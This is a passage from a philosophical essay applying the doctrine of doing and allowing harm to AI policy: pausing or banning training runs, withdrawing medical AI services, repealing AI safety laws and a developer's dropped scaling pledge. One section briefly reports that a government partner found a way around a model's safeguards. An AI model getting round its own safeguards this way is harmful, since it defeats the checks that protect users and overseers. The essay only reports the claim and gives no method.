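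When the service is switched off, all 900 depend on the developer, so strictly speaking Kamm's first reason covers them all. The 600's complaint is about what happened earlier, when the service displaced a treatment they could have had without the developer. McMahan similarly says that someone who takes a fish from water where it could have survived, makes it dependent on his own tank and then stops providing for it has done more than allow it to die.

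How closely a developer resembles this fish-keeper depends on how the alternative disappeared. A developer that bought the older drug's manufacturer and closed it took the alternative away itself. If patients switched because the service was better, and the manufacturer then chose to close, the loss came about through their decisions after the launch. The developer may still have a duty to keep the service running while someone restarts production, but it is harder to say that the developer took anything from the patients.

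A promise of continued treatment gives patients a right to it, so ending the treatment needs a stronger reason. McMahan thinks this need not turn letting die into killing, just as parents' relationship to their baby makes neglecting it far worse without making the neglect a different kind of act. Woollard's theory could give another answer, because she holds that removing a barrier against harm can count as doing harm if someone has a certain kind of prior claim to the barrier.

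Patients can also come to rely on a service without any promise. Suppose Quinn's elderly neighbour turned down another offer to refuel his furnace because he already had a helper. If the helper then stops helping without warning, the neighbour is worse off than if the helper had never come. The helper therefore has a reason to warn him, and a developer has a reason to announce a closure early enough for patients to find other treatment.

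### From the training run to the clinic

Under McMahan's rule, cancelling a training run counts as allowing harm because the model is not yet protecting anyone and is running on the developer's own computers. This holds even if the run would have finished without anyone's help. McMahan agrees here with Foot, Woollard and Kamm, and disagrees with Quinn and Bennett.

Stopping a research programme close to a result feels worse than stopping it earlier, and more is at stake. If the chance of success in the invented example rises from 10% to 90%, the expected number of lives lost through a year's delay rises from 10,000 to 90,000, and the developer needs a much stronger reason to stop. But a nearly finished treatment still protects nobody, so stopping still counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. Likewise, the donor only lets the villagers die, whether the accountant was going to sign in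 an hour or in a month.

The classification changes once the treatment no longer depends on the developer. If a company has published a drug's design and other firms are making it, patients no longer need that company. If the company then destroyed the other firms' supplies, it would resemble the worker who removes the seal from the pipe.

Stopping a clinical trial midway affects several groups of people. Future patients lose a treatment that was never available to them, as in the cancelled run. People already taking the drug lose aid they were receiving. If their disease returns and kills them, McMahan's rule implies that the sponsor who ended the supply let them die. Some may also have given up another treatment to join the trial, and they can further complain that they lost that alternative.

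Stopping a drug can also create a new danger. Persson and Savulescu imagine a patient whose body has adapted so fully to a drug that when doctors stop it, he dies of shock rather than of his disease. They count this as killing, though it resembles the killings that Kamm puts on a par with letting die. In a real trial, a sponsor would at least have to ask whether it could reduce the dose gradually.

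In another of their cases, the drug sets off an allergic reaction that will kill the patient unless the doctors withdraw the drug at once. If they don't, they will have killed him by giving it to him. So a sponsor that stops a trial because the drug is killing people is preventing its earlier act from becoming a killing, even if the patients then die of their original disease. A developer that withdraws a medical model because it has begun to recommend fatal doses is in much the same position.

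Under McMahan's rule, a developer that ends its own working service allows harm, depending on what the patients gave up to use it. An outsider who disables the service does harm, like the enemy in McMahan's example. Some philosophers would put both cases in a third category, between doing and allowing harm.

### Withdrawing and withholding treatment

Doctors face the same question whenever they have too few beds or machines. Many medical ethicists accept the equivalence thesis, which is that if it would be ethical to withhold a treatment from a patient, it is ethical to withdraw it in the same circumstances. Persson and Savulescu find it absurd to forbid people to withdraw aid that they were not obliged to supply in the first place.

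Dominic Wilkinson and Savulescu defended the thesis in *A Costly Separation Between Withdrawing and Withholding Treatment in Intensive Care* (2014). They observed that many clinicians accept scarcity as a reason not to start intensive care but not as a reason to stop it. They examined five arguments for treating the two differently and found only weak reasons for doing so. They also argued that the difference causes deaths, since a patient with little chance of recovery can keep a bed that would have saved someone else. They proposed several remedies, including a time-limited trial, in which doctors start treatment on the understanding that they will stop if it does not help.

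The equivalence thesis compares withdrawing and withholding the same treatment for the same patient in the same circumstances, so it doesn't show that ending a service is equivalent to never launching it when the launch has removed the patients' alternatives. But the argument about harmful consequences still applies to AI. If regulators treat every withdrawal as a killing, they have a reason not to approve a promising medical model until they are sure they will never need to withdraw it, and some patients may die in the meantime. Approving the model for a fixed period and keeping the older treatment available would make stopping easier to justify.

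### The cuts to US foreign aid

In 2025, the US government cancelled most of its Agency for International Development (USAID) programmes. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet*, projected that the cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five. They estimated how mortality had varied with USAID funding across 133 countries between 2001 and 2021, adjusting for other influences, and used the estimates to simulate the years to 2030.

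Such a projection is less certain than its totals suggest. Other donors or national governments may replace some of the money, while closing clinics suddenly may do more damage than past variations in funding would indicate. The projection also counts deaths the same way whether those who made the cuts killed people or let them die.

In May 2025, Bill Gates told the *Financial Times* that Elon Musk, who had helped dismantle the agency, was killing the world's poorest children. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told Congress the same month that no children were dying on his watch. Rubio was disputing whether the deaths were happening. Someone could reject his claim, accept the *Lancet* projection in full, and still deny that "killing" was the right word.

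McMahan's rule gives some support to that denial. The United States had provided the aid, the programmes needed more of its money, and it had not caused most of the diseases involved. A new administration also takes over the old one's role, much as one doctor takes over a patient from another. The cuts would then count as letting people die on an enormous scale, and would still need a reason proportionate to the loss.

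This argument treats the administration as the donor who telephones his accountant, but Congress had appropriated the money. If the administration had no authority to cancel the spending, it was more like an accountant who stops a payment the donor wants to make, and McMahan's defence of the donor doesn't apply to the accountant. His rule also gives the administration less protection where a programme had displaced local services, or where officials stopped clinics from handing out medicines the clinics already owned. So the claim that the cuts killed people may be true of only some of the deaths.

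### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order also led to the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026, though the government had not provided them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or the similar but less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

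The government cited national security. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), a trusted government partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that provided Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it described the flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them too. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

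The order did not directly forbid access by Americans. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that the company had pledged to deter and address the models' security risks.

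This makes it harder to say who withdrew the service. Anthropic provided the models and switched them off, which under McMahan's rule would normally count as ending its own aid. But he also holds that a doctor who flips a switch at a patient's request carries out the patient's decision. By the same reasoning, Anthropic was carrying out the government's decision when it cut off foreign users, and the government was not the provider. If a foreign user had died because they lost access to the model, the government would have been closer to the enemy with the net than to the firefighter. The case of American users is less clear because Anthropic chose to cut them off too, though it had little choice because the order took effect immediately.

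The suspension probably did little to delay medical research. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable had been public for less than two weeks, too short a time for many people to have given up much to rely on it. Fable also passed certain biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of answering them, and Opus 4.8 kept working throughout the suspension.

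## Removing protection and the normal course of events

AI may come to protect people against disease, cyberattacks and other catastrophes, so critics of a slowdown can say that slowing AI takes protection away. Critics of deregulation can say the same about lifting safety rules, which protect people against AI. Both arguments describe somebody removing a barrier, and both depend on whether the barrier already exists and whom it belongs to.

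Cancelling the training of a model that might one day find a medical treatment removes no barrier to harm, because the treatment does not exist yet. But if a hospital already relies on a model to spot intruders in its network, a state that orders the hospital to switch the model off removes working protection. A ban on training the next version leaves the current model in place, although it may protect the hospital less well as attackers improve. Similarly, a legislature removes a barrier when it repeals a rule in force, but not when it votes down a bill.

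### Whose barrier it is

Woollard tests whether ownership matters with a case in which Y is in a car rolling towards a cliff. A large rock would stop the car, but X pushes the rock out of the way and Y dies. If Y has no special claim to the rock, X allows his death. If Y owns the rock and put it there in case his car ever rolled, X does the harm. Woollard's exception applies when the victim owns the barrier or has a claim to it that does not rest on need. Blair reports that it also applies when a third party owns the barrier and has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim.

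The clause about third parties covers the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net, because the firefighter put it there for the man who jumped. It would also cover a state that disabled the hospital's software, because the hospital runs it partly for its patients. But suppose a man builds a wall to shelter his own garden, and it happens to keep floodwater out of his neighbour's house. Under this rule, a vandal who knocks down the wall wrongs the builder but only allows the flood to reach the neighbour.

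*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* uses Foot's terms to explain why X does harm when he moves Y's own rock. The rock would have stopped the fatal sequence without any help from X, so by moving it X sustains a sequence that was about to end. This explanation seems to apply equally to a rock that nobody owns, since that rock needs no help from X either, yet X is supposed only to allow the death when he moves it. Ownership must therefore matter in its own right, presumably because Y has a say over his own rock that he lacks over a stray one.

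### The repealed rule

Nobody owns a law as Y owns his rock. Legislators who repeal a safety rule might say that they are only withdrawing their own help, since they made the rule and their officials have to keep enforcing it. If they are right, they allow the harm that follows, and McMahan's test for withdrawn aid gives the same result. Citizens might answer that legislators hold the rule in trust for the people it protects, which would make repealing it more like pushing away Y's rock.

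Citizens could also appeal to a claim that, unlike a patient's claim to an unfinished treatment, does not rest on need. People threatened by a dangerous model have a negative right that its developer not harm them, however well off they are. But they hold that right against the developer, and it does not by itself entitle them to any particular rule. If a state repeals a licensing requirement but keeps inspections and strict liability, it may still protect them adequately. They have a better case for saying that the repealed rule was theirs if it was their only protection, especially if the state has a duty to protect them.

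Other philosophers would not insist that the repeal either does harm or allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Timothy Hall's view that removing a barrier denies someone a resource, and that the morality of doing so depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Hall adds that the constraints on such denials, unlike the constraint against ordinary harming, do not come from rights that people have before any political order exists. This fits a statute well, since a statute exists only within a political order. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. If doing harm needed five times the justification of allowing it, as in the invented example, the repeal would need more justification than allowing harm but less than five times as much.

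American politics up to December 2026 includes some partial matches. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state was removing its own protection, which was not yet in effect because Colorado had postponed the Act's start to 30 June. Under McMahan's rule, the state would only be allowing any harm that the old Act would have prevented.

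The federal government has tried to override AI laws that states made. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law displaces conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Neither measure is a statute, and on 2 December 2026 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

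If an override succeeded, the federal government would be removing a barrier that a state had put up to protect its own residents. Woollard's clause about third parties would then apply, and the federal government would be doing harm to anyone the state law would have saved. It would have a better defence if it replaced the state law with an equally strong rule. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since proposed leaving more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, residents of the stricter states would keep the protection they have.

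In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). There was no law yet to override, so the letter removed no existing protection, just as a ban on training AI removes no existing treatment. Anyone who says that the White House took protection away from Utahns should therefore expect others to say that a pause takes treatment away from patients.

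### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company can also remove a barrier it set up against its own models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, specified the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic gave up that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

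Dropping the pledge looks like allowing harm, because Anthropic made the pledge itself and keeping it would have taken continued restraint. But the pledge guarded against harm from Anthropic itself. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier. A gunman who fires such a gun removes his own barrier in his own gun, and he plainly kills. If Anthropic trained and released a model that killed people, it would likewise have done the harm by training and releasing it, whether or not it had made a pledge. Dropping the pledge makes such a release more likely but harms nobody by itself.

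Models already in use raise a slightly different problem. Suppose a developer's monitoring keeps a released model from attacking hospital computers, and the developer lets the monitoring lapse. The developer is like someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and fails to warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon, though she still could. The philosopher Jason Hanna calls this allowing oneself to have done harm, and he places it between doing and allowing harm. The poisoner must warn the man even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. She would not have to if she were merely allowing his death. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious man to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the poison. By this standard, the developer must keep up the monitoring even when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Anthropic's new policy commits it to maintaining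 or improving its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

If the pledge was a promise to the public, people may also have had a claim to it whether or not they needed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke its promises. Anthropic (2026) answers that it always planned the policy as a living document. A promise is less binding if its maker openly reserves the right to revise it, but it gives little protection if the maker revises it when keeping it becomes burdensome. Somebody who relied on the pledge, such as a legislator who held back a bill because companies had promised to restrain themselves, would have a stronger complaint than somebody who had never heard of it.

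Anthropic defends the change mainly by pointing to its competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also says that some of the safeguards it once envisaged may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate appendix for commitments that relate to competitors. As a claim about consequences, the argument could justify going ahead. It does not show that a developer merely allows the harm its model does, even if a rival would have done the same, and Anthropic does not use it to show this.

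### What would have happened otherwise

That mistake comes from distinguishing doing harm from allowing it by imagining the agent away and seeing whether the harm still happens. Kagan considers a version of this test in which we imagine that the agent had never existed. The case of the starving prince counts against it, since without his brother he would have inherited the throne. In another of Kagan's cases, a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She would have been worse off without him, so if the test measures her overall welfare, he did her no harm. Woollard avoids this result by asking whether the particular injury would still have happened. Otherwise, a developer whose model cured thousands of patients and poisoned a few of them would count as having harmed no one.

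A narrower test compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had merely been absent. Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. This is standard practice in the Gestapo, and if Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The test implies that Franz only allowed the death, but he obviously killed the victim, and Hans's readiness to step in doesn't excuse him.

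In Alan Donagan's test, we imagine that the agent was still present but had "abstained from intervening in the course of nature". In Bennett's counterexample, a man called Henry has an arm that is about to jerk upwards in a spasm and hit an alarm button, but he holds it down. The alarm would have sounded without that effort, so Donagan's test implies that Henry keeps the alarm silent, whereas Bennett thinks he merely refrains from setting it off.

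The tests also give conflicting results for the invented example. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer itself withdraws the service and would have been at work even if the state had not existed.

| Version | Had the agent never existed | Had the agent not acted at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The cancelled run | Allows harm | Allows harm if the run still needed work, otherwise does harm |
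| The forbidden run | Does harm | Does harm |
| The withdrawn service | Allows harm | Does harm |
| The repealed rule | Allows harm | Does harm |

The tests give different results for the service and the rule because in both cases somebody removes protection that they had provided. The people who die are no worse off than if the provider had never existed, but they are worse off than if the provider had left the protection in place.

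Woollard traces the failure over Franz to the assumption that an agent does or allows a harm only if their behaviour affects whether it happens. Her own theory requires only that their behaviour affect how it happens. Blair doubts that this is enough. Suppose a gun's owner fires it, but Jones had rigged it to go off at that moment anyway. The bullet would have left the barrel in the same way if the owner had held back. Woollard replies that if we look closely enough, we will always find some step that depended on the owner, such as the pressure of a finger on the trigger. Blair answers that we can always imagine a backup that copies that step too. The puzzle matters less for AI companies, because a rival's model is very unlikely to come out on the same day with the same flaws.

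### Which course is normal

Donagan's phrase about the course of nature is difficult to apply to a technology, and people who argue about AI can interpret it in two ways. If the normal course of events is continued AI progress, a pause interferes with it and does harm to the patients, while going ahead only allows the accident. If the normal course is a world without advanced AI, going ahead is the interference, and a pause only allows the patients to die of their disease. In the invented example, either option leads to 10,000 expected deaths, so the choice of baseline decides the matter, with the first favouring going ahead and the second favouring delay.

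Neither baseline is believable when applied to everyone. If continued AI progress is the normal course of events, a developer whose model kills 100 million people has only let events take their course, an excuse as bad as Franz's appeal to standard practice. If the normal course is a world without advanced AI, a saboteur who wrecks a working AI medical service has merely returned the patients to that world. McMahan's enemy could say much the same about the man who jumped.

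Woollard's reliance on normal presuppositions introduces its own baseline. In one of her examples, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief steals the car and dies in a crash. On Woollard's theory, the woman does harm because people presuppose that cars have brakes. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where owners regularly remove their brake cables and thieves know it. There, the missing cable would be unsurprising, and the woman would only allow the death. Similarly, if enough developers released models without safeguards, the lack of safeguards would become normal, and each careless release would need less justification than the one before.

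Kamm holds that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where a second cause would have produced the same harm. It does not depend on expectations or on how anyone words the choice. Because this baseline differs from one agent to another, it avoids both bad excuses. The fatal model would not have existed without the developer, and the service would have kept working without the saboteur.

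Kamm was replying to critics who think the doctrine of doing and allowing rests on a bias. People can reverse their choice between the same vaccination programmes when the wording changes from lives saved to lives lost. The critics suspect that we condemn doing harm merely because we see it as a loss rather than a missed gain. Kamm answers that gains and losses are outcomes, whereas doing and allowing are ways of bringing outcomes about. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, illustrates the difference with an apple. I can make you lose your apple by rolling it down a hill, or by not stopping it when it rolls away. I can also make you miss a gain by diverting an apple that was rolling towards you, or by not diverting one that was rolling past. In another of Kamm's cases, a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for antivenom before poisonous snakes reach the town,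 and a sixth healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet the driver still may not run over the sixth person to save the five.

Kamm thinks the only correct baseline in the vaccination problem is that everyone dies, because the disease will kill them unless someone intervenes. On this view, every programme only allows the deaths it fails to prevent, and anyone who sees a programme as killing people has made a mistake that careful thought can correct.

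Colombo agrees that the distinction between doing and allowing is not just one between losses and missed gains. But she objects that Kamm can call one baseline correct only because Kamm already understands doing harm as imposing on someone's body or possessions. She adds that Kamm must dismiss many people's intuitions as confused, although defenders of the distinction rely on such intuitions as evidence for it. Colombo thinks the distinction matters morally but depends partly on what people expect to happen and what they think ought to happen, so in some cases there is no fact about whether an act does harm or allows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later work calls the distinction a useful heuristic that is reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual ones.

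The repealed rule supports her objection. If the legislature had not intervened on the day of the vote, the rule would have stayed in force, but if it had never intervened, there would have been no rule. Kamm's formula does not determine which of these comparisons to use. Kamm would first have to decide whether the rule was the state's own aid, which it could stop giving, or something the citizens already had. The forbidden run is easier for her to classify, since the developer would have carried on under either comparison. But knowing that the state intervened does not settle whether it harmed the patients, because it acted on the developer and the patients died of their disease.

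## Blocking someone else's rescue

Suppose a developer wants to keep working on a treatment and the state makes it stop. A developer that stops voluntarily can say it only withheld its own help, but the state can't, because it is blocking help that someone else wanted to give. Critics who compare a slowdown to killing therefore have a stronger case against a ban than against a voluntary pause.

Yet the state does nothing to the patients themselves. Some philosophers would call what it does doing harm, and others would call it allowing harm. Still others think the answer depends on who owns the means of rescue, or that blocking a rescue belongs in a third category. Comparing these views requires assuming that the forbidden run would have produced the treatment, because otherwise the ban prevented no rescue.

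### A ban as doing harm

On Quinn's test, a developer that cancels its own training run allows harm, because its most direct contribution to the deaths is not finishing the run. When the state forbids the run, the developer is still the one that doesn't finish it, so the state's most direct contribution is the order. An order is an action, so the state does harm. The same is probably true under a licensing system. An official who ignores an application has not acted, but the developer stays idle because the state threatens to punish unlicensed training, and making that threat is an action.

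Bennett would agree for a different reason. Most things the legislators could have done that day, such as debating roads or going home, would have left the developer at work. Only a few would have stopped it, so by his test the legislators' conduct is positively relevant to the deaths. If the ban has no end date, however, nearly everything the next legislature might do will leave it in force, so its members only allow the later deaths by failing to repeal it. Bennett thinks nothing moral follows from either classification.

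Quinn does think the classification matters, but his reason doesn't fit a ban well. He wanted people to have a say over what others do to their bodies. A state that closes a computing centre does nothing to any patient's body and overrides only the developer's decision. So somebody could accept Quinn's test and still doubt that a ban needs as strong a justification as an ordinary killing.

### A ban as allowing harm

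Foot counts enabling a disease to kill, by removing a barrier to it, as allowing harm, and stopping someone from building the barrier seems like the same thing done earlier. But she counts sustaining a harmful sequence that would otherwise have stopped as doing harm. A ban fits that description too, since the disease goes on killing people whom the treatment would have saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woollard's complaint that Foot never explains how to tell enabling from sustaining, and without that explanation her account doesn't settle whether forbidding the run does harm or allows it.

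Samuel Rickless argues in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011) that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. His warning about malice in the case of the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net also applies to Barnett's gunman, who stops a surgeon from operating. The gunman seems to be a murderer, but we naturally assume that he wants the patient dead. If he instead forced the surgeon to leave her patient and treat five others who would die without her, he would still wrong the surgeon, but it would be much less clear that he murdered the patient. A regulator who fears an accident is more like the second gunman than the first, so our horror at the first is weak evidence about a ban.

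Other evidence against Rickless does not depend on malice. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people act on the reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, or that somebody will put one there. Suppose a patient turns down a risky operation because a cure is due next spring, and the state then forbids the cure. Even if the regulator meant well, he has a complaint that a patient who made no such plans does not.

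### Who owns the means of rescue

On McMahan's rule, someone who removes aid lets the victim die only if they provided the aid or act for whoever did. The rule is about taking aid away, but it extends naturally to blocking aid on its way. If a stranger stops the accountant from sending the donor's gift to the village, against the donor's wishes, the stranger does harm, because the gift is not his to withhold. The state is in the stranger's position, so it does harm too. If the state had paid for the run and owned the computers, it would only be allowing the deaths.

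This makes it suspiciously easy for a state to change the classification, because it could buy the developer on Monday, halt the run on Tuesday, and under McMahan's rule would merely have let the patients die. A fair price would compensate the company's owners but do nothing for the patients. This supports the objection in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* that who owns the aid has no bearing on whether removing it kills.

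In Woollard's theory, what people may do in an emergency also depends on the victim's claim to the barrier. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, describes a parked car shielding Victor from a rolling boulder. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives to hospital at once. Bob may take the car if it is his own, but not if it is Victor's.

A state that forbids the run is like someone who moves a car that belongs neither to them nor to Victor. Woollard's theory counts moving the car as doing harm if its owner had legitimately put it there to protect Victor. A developer that has contracted to supply a hospital has arguably done something similar for the hospital's patients, but one that merely hopes to sell a treatment one day has not yet put anything at their disposal. The missing treatment then breaks the chain between the ban and the deaths,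 so the state only allows them. Even so, the state can't simply compare itself to a bystander, because it has acted, and that matters in itself to Woollard.

### Hanser's third category

Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, argues that preventing someone from being saved is distinct from both killing and letting die. Suppose X moves a rock that would have kept Y's car from going over a cliff. Hanser denies that X kills Y. He also thinks that saying X lets Y die stretches the concept too far, because letting someone die means failing to prevent the death, and X has actively stopped something else from preventing it.

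He counts it as a way of doing harm, because the rock would have saved Y's life and X keeps that benefit from him. This holds even if someone else would certainly have moved the rock had X not done so. By the same reasoning, a state cannot excuse its ban by saying that another regulator would have stopped the run anyway. If the rock would have done Y no good, because something else was about to kill him, X would not have harmed him by moving it, though X might still deserve criticism for taking the risk.

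Hanser then claims that preventing someone from being saved infringes a negative right, just as killing does, yet is no worse than letting them die, other things being equal. If he is right, the usual defence of the doctrine fails, because infringing a negative right is not always harder to justify than failing to meet a positive one. He suggests looking at what the right is a right to, rather than whether it is negative or positive. A killer violates the victim's right to continued life, while someone who prevents a rescue, or declines to carry one out, violates at most a right to life-saving aid. Strictly speaking, a person who throws a life preserver to a drowning swimmer gives him something he needs to stay alive, not the rest of his life.

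Some common judgements support this. It seems permissible to take an obstacle that would stop a car with one person in it and use it to stop a car with two, but not to kill one person to save two others. Hanser also suggests that his distinction might explain why someone under fire in a crowd may duck, even though the bullet then hits a bystander behind him, but may not grab the bystander as a shield. Ducking removes an obstacle that would have saved the bystander, while using him as a shield kills him.

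This leniency only partly applies to a ban, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is worse than letting someone die when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. In the forbidden run, those resources belong to the developer. Hanser's view therefore implies that the ban does harm, infringes the patients' negative rights and is worse than letting them die, but it does not make the ban as bad as killing them.

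### Tariffs, bans and the middle position

Critics of trade policy have made much the same charge as critics of AI regulation. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said that American cotton subsidies were "killing the Burkinabe farmers", and the philosopher Thomas Pogge suggested that leaders of rich countries had become "hunger's willing executioners". In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland take the charge literally and reject it, but they don't conclude that the policies are justified.

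Barry and Øverland think a clear case of doing harm has two features. The agent contributes to the harm by doing something, and an unbroken causal process connects that action to the injury. Both are present if a rich country pollutes the ocean and people in a poor country die from eating the fish. Neither is present if people on Earth discover that the inhabitants of Venus are destitute and don't help them. A tariff has only the first feature, because the rich country acts but contributes to deaths by stopping trade that would have prevented them. They call this enabling harm, and a ban on AI development appears to have the same structure.

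They also point out that if tariffs kill, the countries that impose them seem liable to force, since third parties may generally use proportionate force to stop someone from killing, even if the killer is innocent. People who accuse tariffs of killing tend to miss this implication. Likewise, somebody who says that a ban on AI kills patients needs to explain why the patients or their allies may not use force against the officials responsible. The accuser could reply that force would be ineffective, or would do too much damage to lawful government. But if using force seems wrong even before we consider those objections, that is a reason to doubt that the ban kills.

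To show that enabling harm is not as easy to justify as allowing it, Barry and Øverland compare three ways of saving one of your own limbs from a runaway cart. In each case you can do it only by putting a heavy rock in the cart's path:

- You could instead have used the rock to shield Sue from a second cart, which kills her. Here you allow her death, and this seems permissible.
- The rock is already shielding Sue, and you take it away. Here you enable her death, which they think is plainly impermissible.
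- The only place you can put the rock is in a ditch where someone is sitting, and it crushes his skull. Here you do harm, which is also impermissible and arguably worse.

Woollard doesn't think it is obvious that taking the rock from Sue is wrong, so the middle position depends partly on a judgement that not all philosophers share. However, experiments by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland suggest that ordinary people also treat enabling as a separate category.

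Enabling deaths still seems easier to justify than killing when it would save more lives than it costs. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 people a year die of poverty in one poor country and 1,000 in another. Subsidising producers in the first would end the deaths there but double them in the second, so the total would fall from 11,000 to 2,000. Barry and Øverland think the subsidy is plausibly right, while few people would accept killing 1,000 people to save 10,000. They find a tariff with the same results slightly more troubling, because it puts an obstacle in somebody's way instead of helping somebody else. A ban on training AI is like the tariff in this respect. If a state instead paid safety researchers so well that scientists left medicine, that would be more like the subsidy, even if as many patients died as under the ban.

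Barry and Øverland think the reasons against enabling harm are very strong when someone supplies a weapon to a likely murderer, and weaker when someone merely gets out of danger. In a case they take from Kai Draper, you stop a friend's child from rolling into the path of an arrow, and the arrow hits Bill instead. A state's ban is closer to taking the rock from Sue than to this case. The state might say it is keeping its citizens out of the way of an accident, but it does this by stopping the developer's work, not by moving the citizens.

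### Woollard's criticism

Woollard agrees with Barry and Øverland that it matters whether an unbroken sequence leads from the agent to the harm, but she thinks they say too little about what makes a sequence unbroken. In simple cases they appeal to physics. Someone who pushes a cart transfers energy to it, and someone who opens a dam releases energy the dam was holding back. Woollard asks what these two processes have in common, and points out that some sequences, such as a registrar marrying a couple, an online donation or the passing of a law, do not depend on energy in any straightforward way.

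The last example bears directly on the forbidden run. One reason to call the ban enabling is that the sequence depends on a missing treatment. On Woollard's account, that reason holds only if the patients had no suitable claim to the treatment. The fact that no energy passes from the legislature to the patients cannot make the ban a case of enabling, because a law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. A state that ordered hospitals to give patients a poisonous drug would plainly do harm, even though it acted only through legislation.

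Woollard makes the same point about Victor's car. Bob contributes to Victor's death only by removing a barrier, yet she thinks the sequence is unbroken because people expect others to leave alone property they are using to protect themselves. So even if enabling harm is a separate category, not every removal of a barrier belongs in it. She says that to decide whether rich countries do harm through unfair trade agreements, we need to know who has a claim to the barriers those agreements remove. We also need to know who has a claim to the treatments a ban prevents.

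### The surgeon and the scientist

Hanser notes that someone who thwarts a rescuer stands in a morally significant relation to both the person who dies and the rescuer. He sets the relation to the rescuer aside when defining his third category by using a rock as the rescuer, since a rock can't be wronged. A ban does thwart a rescuer, so the developer's complaint has to be judged separately from the patients'.

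Both the surgeon and the patient have a complaint against the gunman in the operating theatre. The surgeon can complain about the use of force, and the patient about the loss of the rescue. Either complaint can exist without the other. If an enemy of the patient bribes the surgeon to go home, nobody has wronged the surgeon, but the patient has a complaint against both the enemy and the surgeon. If a gunman drives the surgeon away and an equally good colleague completes the operation, the surgeon has a complaint, but the patient has lost nothing.

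Barnett's emphasis on force therefore supports the developer's complaint better than the patients'. Suppose a company wants to pause but keeps going because it fears its competitors, so it welcomes a ban that covers every company. The ban does not wrong that company, or wrongs it much less than it wrongs a company that fought the ban in court, but the patients of both companies lose equally.

The case of the scientist forced to retire seems to support the opposite conclusion. Barnett's opponent thought that only the scientist is harmed, and added that even without a working legal system, most people would think it wrong for those who might have benefited from the scientist's discoveries to take revenge. But people may object to revenge because nobody knows whether there would have been any discoveries, or whom they would have saved. Those doubts don't arise for the patient on the operating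 table.

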